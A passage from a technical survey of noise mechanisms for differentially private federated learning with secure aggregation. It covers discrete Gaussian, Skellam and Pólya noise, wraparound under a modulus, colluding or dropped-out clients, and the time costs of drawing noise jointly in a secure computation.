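Rounding can also lengthen the vector, which raises the sensitivity and therefore the noise that privacy requires. With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.001$ and a million coordinates, the length could double in the worst case, although it typically grows by no more than about 12%. The client therefore repeats the rounding until the length is below a limit close to the typical length. The parameter $\beta$ sets this limit, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least $1 - \beta$. In most experiments $\beta$ was about 0.61, so a client needed at most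 2.5 attempts on average. Rejecting long vectors introduces a slight bias, which Kairouz and colleagues prefer to a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails.

Finally, the client adds an independent discrete Gaussian value of scale $\sigma/\gamma$ to each coordinate, reduces the result modulo $m$ and passes it to secure aggregation. The noise in the sum has variance of about $n\sigma^2$ per coordinate in the original units. The server treats results above $m/2$ as negative, undoes the rotation and multiplies by $\gamma$.

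### One coordinate for four clients

The table follows a single coordinate with $\gamma = 0.1$. The values in the second column are those after clipping and rotation. (Dividing before or after the rotation gives the same numbers.)

| Client | Value | Divided by 0.1 | Rounded | Noise | Noisy integer | Modulo 32 | Modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | +1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
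| 2 | −0.17 | −1.7 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | +3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 0.86 | 8.6 | 9 | +2 | 11 | 43, reduced to 11 | 27, reduced to 11 |

With $m = 32$, the server can represent sums from −15 to 16, so it recovers 11 correctly. It multiplies this by 0.1 to get 1.1. The true sum is 0.86. Noise contributes 0.20 of the 0.24 error and rounding contributes 0.04.

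With $m = 16$, each client saves one bit, but the server can represent only sums from −7 to 8. It again receives 11, interprets it as $11 - 16 = -5$, and gets −0.5. Wraparound has added an error of $m\gamma = 1.6$, which the server cannot tell from the number 11. When the server undoes the rotation, the error spreads over the whole vector and shifts each coordinate by $1.6/\sqrt{d}$. One such error in a million coordinates is negligible, but thousands of them can ruin a round.

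### Wraparound affects accuracy, not privacy

Reducing each client's integer before adding gives the same result as adding the unreduced integers and reducing the total. The server's result therefore depends only on the unreduced noisy sum. Because the reduction is post-processing of that sum, any differential privacy guarantee for the unreduced sum also holds for the reduced one.

This is true for every modulus, even $m = 1$. The server would then always receive zero, which would reveal nothing about the clients' updates but would also be useless for training.

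Wraparound also biases the sum, because it turns large positive values into negative ones and vice versa. Chen, Özgür and Kairouz (2022) object in *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* that the noise then no longer averages to zero, which makes it hard to prove how quickly training converges.

### The privacy and accuracy guarantees

Kairouz and colleagues prove that the noisy sum satisfies concentrated differential privacy with $\rho = \varepsilon^2/2$, where to first order

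$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $c$ is the clipping limit, $\sigma$ is the scale of one client's noise in the units of the update, and $n$ is the number of clients that add their noise honestly. The guarantee is at client level. This $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the ordinary differential privacy $\varepsilon$ it converts to. For $c = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, it is 0.2, which converts to about 0.98 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

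The full theorem includes two corrections:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\Delta_2}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} + \tau\sqrt{d} .$$

$\Delta_2$, the largest length an update can have after rounding, replaces $c$. The term $\tau$ is there because a sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. $\tau$ shrinks exponentially in $(\sigma/\gamma)^2$, so it is negligible once each client's noise is several grid steps wide.

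For accuracy, let $\hat{s}$ be the server's estimate and suppose that no update exceeds the clipping limit. With suitable $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$, the expected squared error satisfies

$$E\left[\Big\lVert \hat{s} - \sum_{i=1}^n x_i \Big\rVert_2^2\right] \le O\left(\frac{c^2 d}{\varepsilon^2}\right)
\quad\text{if}\quad
m \ge \tilde{O}\left(n + \varepsilon n\sqrt{n/d} + \sqrt{d}/\varepsilon\right).$$

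The symbol $O$ omits constant factors, and $\tilde{O}$ also omits logarithmic factors. Up to a constant factor, the error is the same as if a trusted server added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $c/\varepsilon$ to each of the $d$ coordinates.

The condition on $m$ follows from the grid spacing and the range the grid must cover. A spacing of about $c/\sqrt{d}$ keeps rounding from lengthening the updates much. After rotation, a typical coordinate of an update is also about $c/\sqrt{d}$, so $n$ updates pointing in the same direction add up to about $n$ grid steps per coordinate. Noise of standard deviation $c/\varepsilon$ covers about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ steps. The middle term keeps the clients' combined rounding error below the noise.

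For 100 clients, a million coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the three terms are 100, 0.2 and 5,000, so the noise rather than the data determines the modulus, and stronger privacy requires more bits. Kairouz and colleagues leave open whether a better mechanism could use a smaller modulus.

### Choosing the grid for a fixed number of bits

In practice, the designer often starts from a communication budget of $B$ bits per coordinate, so that $m = 2^B$, and then chooses $\gamma$. A coarse grid increases the rounding error, while a fine grid covers a smaller range and causes more wraparound. Kairouz and colleagues estimate the spread of each coordinate of the sum as

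$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{(cn)^2}{d} + \frac{n\gamma^2}{4} + n\sigma^2 ,$$

where the terms account for the data, the rounding and the noise. They choose $\gamma$ so that the range $\gamma 2^B$ covers $k$ standard deviations on either side of zero.

If the coordinates were Gaussian with exactly this spread, 4.6% of them would wrap around at $k = 2$, 0.27% at $k = 3$ and 0.006% at $k = 4$. In a model with a million weights, that would be about 46,000, 2,700 and 63 coordinates per round. The actual numbers are usually lower, because the formula assumes that all clients' updates point in the same direction.

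### Experiments against central noise

Kairouz and colleagues compared the mechanism with a baseline of continuous Gaussian noise in the central model. In the simplest test, each client held a random vector of length 10 and the server estimated the mean. With 16 bits per coordinate, the error was nearly the same as the baseline's. At $k = 2$, wraparound left a visible gap to the baseline. Larger values of $k$ closed this gap when there were many bits per coordinate, but increased the error when there were few.

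They then trained three models. One used Federated EMNIST, which contains 671,585 images of handwritten digits and letters, grouped by writer. The other two used the Stack Overflow data, which contain more than 100 million sentences from the programming site, grouped by user. One of these predicted a question's tags and the other predicted the next word.

| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Weights | Rounds |
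|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated EMNIST | 3,400 | 100 | 1,018,174 | 1,500 |
| Stack Overflow tags | 342,477 | 60 | 5,000,500 | 1,500 |
| Stack Overflow next word | 342,477 | 100 | 4,050,748 | 1,600 |

With enough bits, the mechanism essentially matched the baseline on these tasks. On EMNIST, a slight gap remained at $\varepsilon = 3$ and $k = 4$, which Kairouz and colleagues attribute mainly to looser privacy accounting for the discrete noise. When bits were scarce, repeating the rounding until the vector was short enough could determine whether the EMNIST model learned at all, but it made little difference when bits were plentiful. With only 12 bits, the tag-prediction model failed to converge at every privacy budget except the loosest, $\varepsilon = 15$.

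A larger run on next-word prediction used 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits. The mechanism again performed as well as continuous Gaussian noise at three noise levels. When the noise in the sum had a standard deviation of half the clipping limit, $\varepsilon$ was about 10 for the whole training. At 0.3 times the limit, it was 234. The setting chosen to preserve accuracy used only 0.07 times the limit and reached about 25.2% accuracy, so its $\varepsilon$ must have been even higher. A mechanism can match the accuracy of central noise and still give weak privacy if the central noise is small.

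The reported budgets for the training runs also do not apply to the server. They hold only if the adversary does not know which clients took part in each round, an assumption that lowers $\varepsilon$ considerably. Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is reasonable for an outside analyst who receives the model, but not for the server that contacts the clients. For the large run with $\varepsilon \approx 10$, the conversion formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 12.5 for a single round at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ if the server knows that a client took part. The single-round figure is the relevant one for gradient inversion, because the server attacks individual rounds.

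### A modulus at which wraparound never happens

Discrete Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a larger modulus makes wraparound rarer but not impossible. The same is true of Skellam noise, the difference of two Poisson variables, which *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) uses instead. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* (2026) also requires discrete Laplace noise to stay below the size of the number system, but this noise is unbounded and can meet that requirement only with high probability.

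With bounded noise, a designer can exclude wraparound entirely. If no client's rounded coordinate exceeds $A$ in absolute value and no noise share exceeds $b$, the sum lies between $-n(A+b)$ and $n(A+b)$. It is always correct if

$$m \ge 2n(A+b) + 1 .$$

For the four clients in the table, with $A = 5$ and $b = 3$, this gives $m \ge 65$, which takes 7 bits instead of 5. With joint noise, only one noise value enters the sum, so the condition becomes $m \ge 2(nA + b) + 1$.

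The designer also has to guarantee $A$. Random rotation makes large coordinates unlikely, but a rotated update could still have nearly all its length in one coordinate. Clipping each coordinate after the rotation would prevent this but introduce some distortion. Chen and colleagues instead use Kashin's representation, which rewrites a vector using somewhat more coordinates so that none can exceed a fixed multiple of $c/\sqrt{d}$.

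With many clients, ruling out overflow takes more bits than making it unlikely, because the largest possible total noise grows in proportion to the number of clients, $n$, while its typical size grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose 10,000 clients each add a share of noise with standard deviation 4 and a maximum of 12. The total could reach 120,000, but its standard deviation is only 400. Covering every possible noise value takes about six more bits per coordinate than covering five standard deviations. Strict bounds on additive noise also generally rule out pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$). Systems that release several sums must prevent overflow in each one. *Progressive-Resolution Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lets clients upload once and the server release the result at several levels of precision, so it has to prevent overflow separately at every level.

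Chen and colleagues' Poisson binomial mechanism uses each value to generate a random integer instead of adding noise to the value. A client with a value $x$ between $-c$ and $c$ flips $b$ coins, each with probability $p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \theta x/c$ of landing heads, and sends the number of heads. The parameter $\theta$, at most 1/4, controls how strongly $x$ affects the coins. With $c = 1$, $\theta = 1/4$ and $x = 0.4$, the probability is 0.6, so four coins give 2.4 heads on average. With $n$ clients, the server subtracts the $nb/2$ heads expected from fair coins from the total and rescales the result to get an unbiased estimate.

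Every client sends a number from 0 to $b$, so the sum over $n$ clients cannot exceed $nb$. With 1,000 clients and two coins each, the sum is at most 2,000 and fits into 11 bits. With 16 coins each, it needs 14 bits. Chen and colleagues found that the error approached that of continuous Gaussian noise as the number of coins increased. Stronger privacy needs fewer coins or a smaller $\theta$, so the number of bits falls as privacy increases, whereas with additive noise it rises.

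They also tested a smaller modulus that allowed wraparound only for sums more than about 5.5 standard deviations from the centre. This saved one bit per coordinate and hardly changed the error, so excluding wraparound completely does little for accuracy. The stronger reasons to exclude it are that the sum is unbiased and the convergence proof is simpler.

### The dithered Gaussian mechanism

The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism rounds before adding noise, which raises the sensitivity and requires a separate privacy analysis. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, July 2026) reverses the order. Its mechanism has the same output distribution as adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the exact value and then rounding to a grid with spacing $\xi$. A public random number shifts the grid, and this shift is the "dither".

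For example, suppose the exact value is 0.86 and the noise is 0.21. The grid spacing is 0.5, and the shift places grid points at 0.15, 0.65 and 1.15. The noisy value is 1.07, so the mechanism releases 1.15. Rounding only post-processes the output of the Gaussian mechanism, so the result has the same privacy guarantee as that mechanism, and existing methods for adding up privacy loss over many training steps apply directly.

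An implementation can sample a grid point directly, without generating the continuous noise. The probability of each point is the area under the Gaussian curve between the two neighbouring rounding boundaries. Averaged over the random shift, the total error is Gaussian noise plus an independent uniform error between $-\xi/2$ and $\xi/2$, so its variance is $\sigma^2 + \xi^2/12$. At $\xi = \sigma$, this is about 8% higher than the variance of the Gaussian noise alone.

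The mechanism's main benefit is that it needs few high-quality random bits. By Kalinin and Pagh's bound, it needs at most 2.7 bits of private randomness per coordinate at $\xi = \sigma$, however large the noise, while a discrete Gaussian with a scale of 1,000 grid steps needs about 12. When Kalinin and Pagh trained an image classifier and fine-tuned a language model with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 8, accuracy closely matched that of ordinary Gaussian noise. Cryptographically secure noise made training 3% to 7% slower, compared with about 45% and 320% for the discrete Gaussian implementation they tested.

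All of this assumes that one trusted party holds the exact sum. Kalinin and Pagh suggest secure aggregation as future work and say the obstacle is that their mechanism "is not additive". Rounding a sum can give a different result from summing rounded values. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, two clients with noisy values of 0.4 and 0.4 have a sum of 0.8, which rounds to 1. If each client rounds separately, both send 0, and the total is 0. Two clients with 0.8 and 0 have the same noisy sum, but they send 1 and 0, for a total of 1.

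When clients round their noisy values separately, the sum of the rounded values depends on more than the noisy total, so it is not post-processing of a single Gaussian mechanism applied to the sum. Only the Gaussian guarantee for each client's own value still holds, and it is weak because each client adds only a small share of the noise. *Compression with Exact Error Distribution for Federated Learning* (2023) proposed aggregation schemes that use layered quantisers instead of a single fixed grid, so that the error after rounding exactly follows a chosen distribution, such as a Gaussian.

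## Noise drawn in shares by clients or jointly in a secure computation

Each client can add a share of the noise to the sum, or the parties can jointly draw a single noise value that none of them knows. Clients can produce shares in almost no time, but the total noise falls short if some of them collude or drop out. Drawing the noise jointly avoids that shortfall but takes far more time and communication.

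### Noise that splits into any number of shares

Ideally, the total noise has the same distribution whether 50 clients take part or 5,000. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy*, call a distribution infinitely divisible if this is possible for every number of clients $n$, meaning that $n$ independent draws from some share distribution add up to noise with exactly the intended distribution.

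Skellam noise is the simplest integer noise for clients to draw in shares. A Poisson variable counts independent random events, such as phone calls in an hour, and the sum of independent Poisson variables is another Poisson variable whose mean is the sum of their means. Skellam noise of variance $\mu$ is the difference of two independent Poisson variables with mean $\mu/2$, so each of $n$ clients can draw two Poisson variables with mean $\mu/(2n)$ and add their difference to its update. For 100 clients and a total variance of 100, each client's two variables have mean 0.5. Skellam noise satisfies Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes privacy loss easier to track over many rounds and implies ordinary differential privacy with a positive $\delta$.

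Discrete Laplace noise, which gives pure differential privacy, splits in a less obvious way. Its shares come from the Pólya distribution, also called the negative binomial, which has the probabilities

$$P[X = k] = \frac{\Gamma(k+r)}{\Gamma(r)\, k!} \, (1-p)^k \, p^r , \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

For whole-number $r$, a Pólya variable counts the failures before the $r$-th success in independent trials with success probability $p$. Its probability formula also works for fractional $r$ because the gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial. The sum of independent Pólya variables with the same $p$ is another Pólya variable, whose $r$ is the sum of their $r$ values. Adding $n$ variables with $r = 1/n$ therefore gives $r = 1$, which is the geometric distribution. The difference of two independent geometric variables with $p = 1 - e^{-1/t}$ is discrete Laplace noise with scale $t$. Each of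 the $n$ clients draws two independent Pólya variables with this $p$ and $r = 1/n$, and submits their difference.

Most of these shares are zero. With 100 clients and $t = 100$, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 141, yet a given client adds no noise to a given coordinate about 91% of the time. The client's own share therefore gives no protection in most coordinates.

Discrete Laplace noise is not always the most accurate choice for pure differential privacy. If the sensitivity $\Delta$ is above 1 and $\varepsilon$ is large, a step-shaped distribution called the staircase has a smaller squared error, but it is not infinitely divisible. Harrison and Manurangsi propose the multi-scale discrete Laplace instead, a sum of independent discrete Laplace variables with different scales. Each of them splits into Pólya shares, so the sum does too. For $\varepsilon \ge 1$, its squared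 error is at most of order

$$\min\left(\Delta^3 e^{-\varepsilon}, \; \Delta^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/3}\right),$$

which matches the staircase up to a constant factor. With $\Delta = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, this expression is about 0.05, while ordinary discrete Laplace noise has a variance of 1.84. The improvement is large only where the privacy guarantee is already weak.

### Why discrete Gaussians do not add up exactly

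Suppose two clients each add discrete Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$. Their total is $s$ whenever one draws $x$ and the other $s - x$. Multiplying the two probabilities, adding over all $x$ and completing the square gives

$$P[\text{total} = s] \;\propto\; e^{-s^2/4\sigma^2} \sum_{x=-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(x - s/2)^2/\sigma^2} .$$

The factor before the sum has the shape of a discrete Gaussian with variance parameter $2\sigma^2$. For real-valued noise, the sum would be an integral with the same value for every $s$. For integer noise, the sum has one value when $s$ is even, because $s/2$ is an integer, and another when $s$ is odd, because $s/2$ is halfway between two integers. At $\sigma = 0.5$, odd totals are 29% less likely, relative to even ones, than in a true discrete Gaussian. The difference is 0.02% at $\sigma = 1$ and about $3 \times 10^{-15}$% at $\sigma = 2$.

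The term $\tau\sqrt{d}$ in the guarantee of the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism covers this gap. If the total noise is fixed, each client's share becomes narrower as more clients join, and the gap widens. For example, if the total has a standard deviation of 50 grid steps, each of 10,000 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps. At these values, Capano and colleagues cite a bound on the privacy loss that is a million times larger for discrete Gaussian noise than for Skellam noise. A finer grid would solve the problem but use more bits per coordinate. Capano and colleagues recommend Skellam noise for shares, partly because drawing discrete Gaussian noise can take up to 40% longer.

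### Bounded noise cannot split indefinitely

Suppose the total noise always lies between $-b$ and $b$, and is the sum of independent shares drawn by $n$ clients from the same distribution. No share can exceed $b/n$ in absolute value, because all the clients might draw that value at once and push the total outside these bounds. Each share therefore has a variance of at most $b^2/n^2$, and the total has a variance of at most $b^2/n$. If the noise were infinitely divisible, this limit would hold for every $n$, and since $b^2/n$ shrinks towards zero, the total variance would have to be zero. Bounded noise is therefore infinitely divisible only if it is constant.

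If clients draw independent, identically distributed integer shares, the range of the total noise limits how many clients can take part. Noise between −3 and 3 has a range of six, so with seven clients each share would have a range of less than one and would have to be constant. Some bounded distributions can be split among a limited number of clients. For example, the number of heads in 1,000 coin flips can be split among 10 clients with 100 flips each or among 1,000 clients with one flip each, but not among 1,001.

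Designers can instead fix the distribution of each share. The sum is then bounded, but its distribution changes with the number of clients. If each client adds −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, two clients produce totals from −2 to 2 with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, so a total of 1 is twice as likely as a total of 2. With 100 clients, the total ranges from −100 to 100, and its distribution is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.2. A total of 99 is then 100 times as likely as a total of 100.

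When clients drop out, the noise changes in shape as well as size. Differential privacy limits ratios of probabilities that depend on this shape, so the designer has to analyse each number of clients separately or find a bound that covers them all. Harrison and Manurangsi note that existing proofs often require a minimum number of clients for sums of coin flips and a maximum number for sums of discrete Gaussians. Truncating infinitely divisible noise also weakens its privacy guarantee. Harrison and Manurangsi mention concurrent work that shifts and truncates a relative of discrete Laplace noise and obtains only approximate differential privacy, with a positive $\delta$.

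### When clients collude or drop out

Suppose a system relies on noise from 100 clients, but 20 of them collude with the server. They reveal their updates and noise shares, and the server subtracts both from the sum. Only 80 noise shares then protect the other 80 updates. If 20 clients drop out instead, 80 shares also remain. If 20 collude and another 20 drop out, only 60 remain.

The table shows how the guarantee weakens in two cases. The Gaussian column continues the earlier example, with a clipping limit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each client's noise, and assumes the shares are several grid steps wide. The Laplace column is for a single integer with sensitivity 1 and a planned $\varepsilon$ of 1.

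| Shares left out of 100 | Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ | Discrete Laplace noise, $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 11.60 | 5.60 |

The Laplace figures follow from Harrison and Manurangsi's formula for the difference of two Pólya variables. If only a fraction $\beta$ of the shares remains, the noise is no longer discrete Laplace, but it still gives pure differential privacy, and $\varepsilon$ rises by about $\ln(1/\beta)$ for sensitivity 1. Losing a fifth of the shares therefore weakens privacy only moderately with either kind of noise, while losing nearly all of them leaves little protection.

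The usual remedy is to make every share larger. Clients have to do this in advance, because they add their noise before anyone knows who will drop out. If the total needs variance $\sigma^2$ and the system should tolerate $t$ colluding clients and $s$ dropouts, Capano and colleagues give the requirement

$$\sigma_{\text{share}}^2 \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{n - t - s} .$$

In the example with 20 missing shares, each client adds 1/80 of the variance instead of 1/100. If every client is honest and stays online, the total variance is 25% higher than necessary and the typical error is 12% higher. For Pólya shares, clients use $r = 1/80$. The surplus noise doesn't weaken privacy, because adding independent noise to an already private result is post-processing.

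To protect against 99 colluding clients, each client has to add the full variance $\sigma^2$, so the total variance is 100 times as large, as in the local model. Capano and colleagues found that planning for all but one of 100 clients to collude reduced accuracy by up to 70 percentage points. Each client needs to add the full variance if the server supplies all the other participants.

Franzese, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning*, simulated ten clients training part of a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences. Accuracy was 89.7% with a single central noise value per coordinate, 88.5% when the clients' shares of noise were large enough to withstand five colluding clients, and 83.4% when they were large enough to withstand nine. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, shares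 large enough for nine colluding clients lowered accuracy by 17.7 percentage points.

These calculations assume that the honest clients draw their noise correctly. A client that submits zero noise weakens the total as much as a colluding one does, and the masks prevent the server from noticing. In *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy*, Fu and Wang (2024) tested a check, run inside a secure computation, that compares the summed noise with its intended distribution. Adding up shares for 4,096 noise values took 3 to 6 seconds without the check and about 27 minutes with it. At the chosen threshold, the check is designed to reject correct noise 5% of the time.

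Clients can also use noise shares that they do not know and therefore cannot subtract. In one version described by Capano and colleagues, each client receives several encrypted noise values from others and picks one without seeing it. In another, the client encrypts several values of its own and the server secretly selects one. The work grows with the number of values offered, and the systems they surveyed used this method only to add noise once, at the end of training. Used this way, it would not protect the sums that the server receives in each round.

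### Joint noise from secret coin flips

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate with values that none of them can see. They hold each value as secret shares, which are distinct from noise shares and resemble the pieces of the clients' mask keys in secure aggregation. Working only with secret shares, the parties add up the updates, draw a noise value and add it to the sum. They then reveal only the noisy sum. The parties may be the clients themselves or a few servers to which the clients send secret shares of their updates.

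To flip a fair secret coin, each party picks a random bit, and the result is 1 if an odd number of parties picked 1. If at least one party picks at random and keeps its bit secret, the result is fair and the others cannot predict it. To flip a biased coin that lands on 1 with a chosen probability $p$, the parties treat a string of fair secret bits as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 if that number is smaller than $p$. They always compare every digit, because stopping early would reveal something about the result.

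The binary digits of a geometric variable are independent of one another, so biased coins are enough to produce one. If $G$ has the digits $G_0, G_1, G_2, \dots$, then

$$P[G = k] \;\propto\; e^{-k/t} = \prod_i e^{-2^i G_i / t} ,$$

and digit $i$ is 1 with probability $e^{-2^i/t}/(1 + e^{-2^i/t})$. For $t = 4$, the digits worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 1 with probabilities of 44%, 38%, 27% and 12%. To turn $G$ into discrete Laplace noise, the parties flip one coin to decide whether the noise is zero. If it is not, they take $G + 1$ and flip another coin for the sign.

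A protocol can handle only a fixed number $\kappa$ of binary digits, so the noise never exceeds $2^\kappa$ in absolute value. Joint noise is therefore bounded in practice, even if the intended distribution is not, and some designers choose a bounded discrete Laplace distribution from the start. Cutting off an unbounded distribution and rounding the coins' probabilities both increase $\delta$ slightly. In Fu and Wang's 2024 benchmark, the increase is $2(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$ times the combined deviation from the intended distribution. If the deviation is $2^{-64}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the increase is negligible, at about $4 \times 10^{-19}$.

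Discrete Gaussian noise takes more work. The usual method draws a discrete Laplace value and accepts or rejects it at random, repeating until it accepts one. The number of attempts would reveal information about the noise, so the parties draw a fixed number of candidates, large enough that at least one is very likely to be accepted, and secretly select the first accepted one.

### Joint noise from table lookups

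Franzese and colleagues replace most of this calculation with random draws from tables. A table with four equally likely entries can represent any probabilities that are multiples of one quarter. To represent other probabilities, the parties make some entries refer to another table instead of holding a value.

For a coin that should land on heads with probability 55%, the first table contains two entries for heads, one for tails and one blank. The blank must supply the missing 5% for heads and 20% for tails, so the second table contains three entries for tails and another blank. After two tables, only 1/16 of the probability remains unassigned. Each additional table reduces the remainder by at least half, so 64 tables bring the error below $2^{-64}$. The method works for any discrete distribution with a finite range, and the parties can first truncate an infinite one where the remaining probability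 is negligible.

To hide which entry they have chosen, the parties create an encrypted list with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. They multiply each table entry by the matching entry in this list and add the results, using homomorphic encryption to avoid decrypting anything. They also go through every table each time, so nobody can learn anything about the noise from the number of lookups.

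### Scaling can undo the protection

Several systems produce joint noise by drawing a standard Laplace or Gaussian value and multiplying it by a public factor $s$. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, show that this can void the privacy guarantee, however large the noise is. Computers store the standard value as a whole number of grid steps, so multiplying it by 3, for example, produces only multiples of 3 steps. Suppose an attacker knows that the exact sum is either 5 or 6 steps and sees a noisy result of 11. The noise must have been 6 or 5, and only 6 is a multiple of 3, so the exact sum was 5.

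Fu and Wang tested this attack on two published designs, one of them a federated learning system with 100 clients and a model of 26,010 weights. They removed one random record from a client's batch and tried to tell from one noisy sum whether the record had been there. The attack was right in every trial with $s \ge 2$. The success rate of a standard statistical guess that ignored the gaps in the grid fell to 61% as the noise grew. The designs' published code did not include the noise protocols, so Fu and Wang built them from the papers' descriptions.

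The attack distinguishes two datasets the attacker already knows, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown image, but differential privacy is supposed to prevent even this. Noise shares could have the same flaw if clients drew them on a coarser grid than their rounded updates. For example, if every share were a multiple of 3, the noisy sum would reveal the remainder of the exact sum after division by 3.

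Fu and Wang draw an integer directly at the full resolution, using biased coins. The coins are independent, so the parties can flip them all at once. Earlier software flipped them one after another, waiting for messages at each step. Parallel flipping reduced the number of message exchanges by a factor of 476 to 1,733.

### Time and communication

Capano and colleagues timed several methods for generating noise jointly among three honest-but-curious servers on a wide-area network. One run took 6 seconds for continuous Laplace noise, 19 seconds for continuous Gaussian noise and almost four minutes for discrete Gaussian noise. With two servers and protection against a malicious server, discrete Gaussian noise took 27 minutes. Skellam noise, which is easy to produce in shares, took about 20 minutes even on a local network. Its sampler needs many repetitions when the variance is large, and the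 team had to add up 1,542 smaller Skellam values to avoid numerical errors.

Protocols that draw many values together are much faster. In Fu and Wang's 2024 benchmark, drawing a discrete Gaussian value with protection against malicious parties took about 0.2 seconds, so a million values would still take more than two days.

The table compares the two more recent methods for discrete Gaussian noise with a scale of 967. The figures are averages per noise value in a large batch, and the data column shows the traffic among all parties. Both methods assume honest-but-curious parties but remain secure if all but one collude.

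| Method | Parties | Local network | Wide-area network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup (2025) | 2 | 0.09 s | 0.10 s | 0.72 MB |
| Table lookup (2025) | 16 | 0.06 s | 0.25 s | 11.59 MB |
| Parallel coins (2026) | 2 | 0.0017 s | 0.10 s | 0.13 MB |
| Parallel coins (2026) | 16 | 0.04 s | 0.24 s | 15.10 MB |

Fu and Wang copied the table-lookup figures from the 2025 paper instead of repeating the measurements, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. Parallel coins are clearly faster only on a local network. Over long distances, the two methods take about the same time.

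At these rates, two parties would take 28 minutes to draw a million noise values on a local network with parallel coins, and about 28 hours on a wide-area network. Sixteen parties would need 11 hours on a local network and exchange 15 terabytes. The handwriting model in Kairouz and colleagues' experiments had about a million weights and trained for 1,500 rounds. Drawing the noise for all those rounds would take about a month, even in the fastest of these settings.

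Generating noise jointly is more practical when the update is short. Franzese and colleagues had ten clients train only a small set of additional inputs and the final layers of a language model. They estimated that generating the noise for one round would take 8 to 12 minutes on a wide-area network and require 20 to 30 gigabytes of communication. They concluded that this overhead is easiest to justify when the system must withstand many colluding clients.

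When there are many clients, the number that take part in drawing the noise also matters. According to *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree*, communication generally grows with the square of the number of parties. A small random group can instead draw the noise and distribute it to all clients as secret shares, which makes communication proportional to the number of clients. If at most a fifth of the clients are corrupt, the probability that a group of 18 contains no honest client is below one in a trillion. This works only if the attacker cannot influence the choice of the group or corrupt its members afterwards.

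Letting a separate server draw the noise alone and add it in encrypted form involves less overhead. Capano and colleagues estimate that this lengthens a round of federated learning by about 10%. Because the server holds the noise values, it must never have access to the noisy sum or collude with anyone who does.

For updates with millions of coordinates, noise shares are the practical choice. In Capano and colleagues' tests, drawing them lengthened each round by only about 2%. Larger shares can compensate for a minority of colluding or missing clients, though they modestly reduce accuracy. Joint noise is better suited to short updates, or to a few well-connected servers when delay is acceptable.

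## What bounded noise with zero failure probability can guarantee

Bounded noise prevents wraparound if the modulus is large enough. Pure differential privacy prevents outputs that would be possible only with a particular person's data. A mechanism that only adds independent noise to the sum cannot do both. Designers can combine bounded noise with $\delta = 0$ if they restrict the output, let sums wrap around or make the probabilities depend on the data. Each option reduces accuracy or increases computing time.

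### Three kinds of failure

"Zero failure probability" can refer to the privacy guarantee, to the program that draws the noise or to the size of the error.

The relevant quantity for the privacy guarantee is $\delta$. Mechanisms with the same $\delta$ can fail in very different ways, so the description of it in Fu and Wang's 2024 benchmark, "the probability that privacy is violated", is convenient shorthand. A mechanism that publishes one person's full record with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Gaussian noise can have the same $\delta$, but its rare large values usually shift the odds only somewhat further than $e^{\varepsilon}$ allows.

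The sampler, the program that draws the noise, fails if it returns no value or uses the wrong probabilities. An error of at most 1% in every probability raises $\varepsilon$ by about 0.02 and leaves $\delta$ at zero. Rounding a small probability down to zero is more serious because no increase in $\varepsilon$ can make up for it. A sampler that uses 64 random bits cannot give any value a positive probability below $2^{-64}$, so it must cut off the tails of a discrete Laplace distribution. Any sampler with a fixed number of random bits therefore produces bounded noise.

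An exact sampler for unbounded noise needs a variable number of bits, and its running time can reveal information about the noise. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* (2025) builds on a method by Balcer and Vadhan that avoids this by drawing from a slightly altered discrete Laplace distribution on a finite range. The method always takes the same time and still gives pure differential privacy for histograms.

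The error is too large if the noise exceeds the promised limit or makes the sum wrap around. Either event harms accuracy, not privacy. Discrete Laplace noise from an exact sampler has $\delta = 0$ but can cause wraparound. Noise between −10 and 10 cannot cause wraparound if the modulus is large enough, but its $\delta$ is positive.

### Why adding bounded noise cannot give a delta of zero

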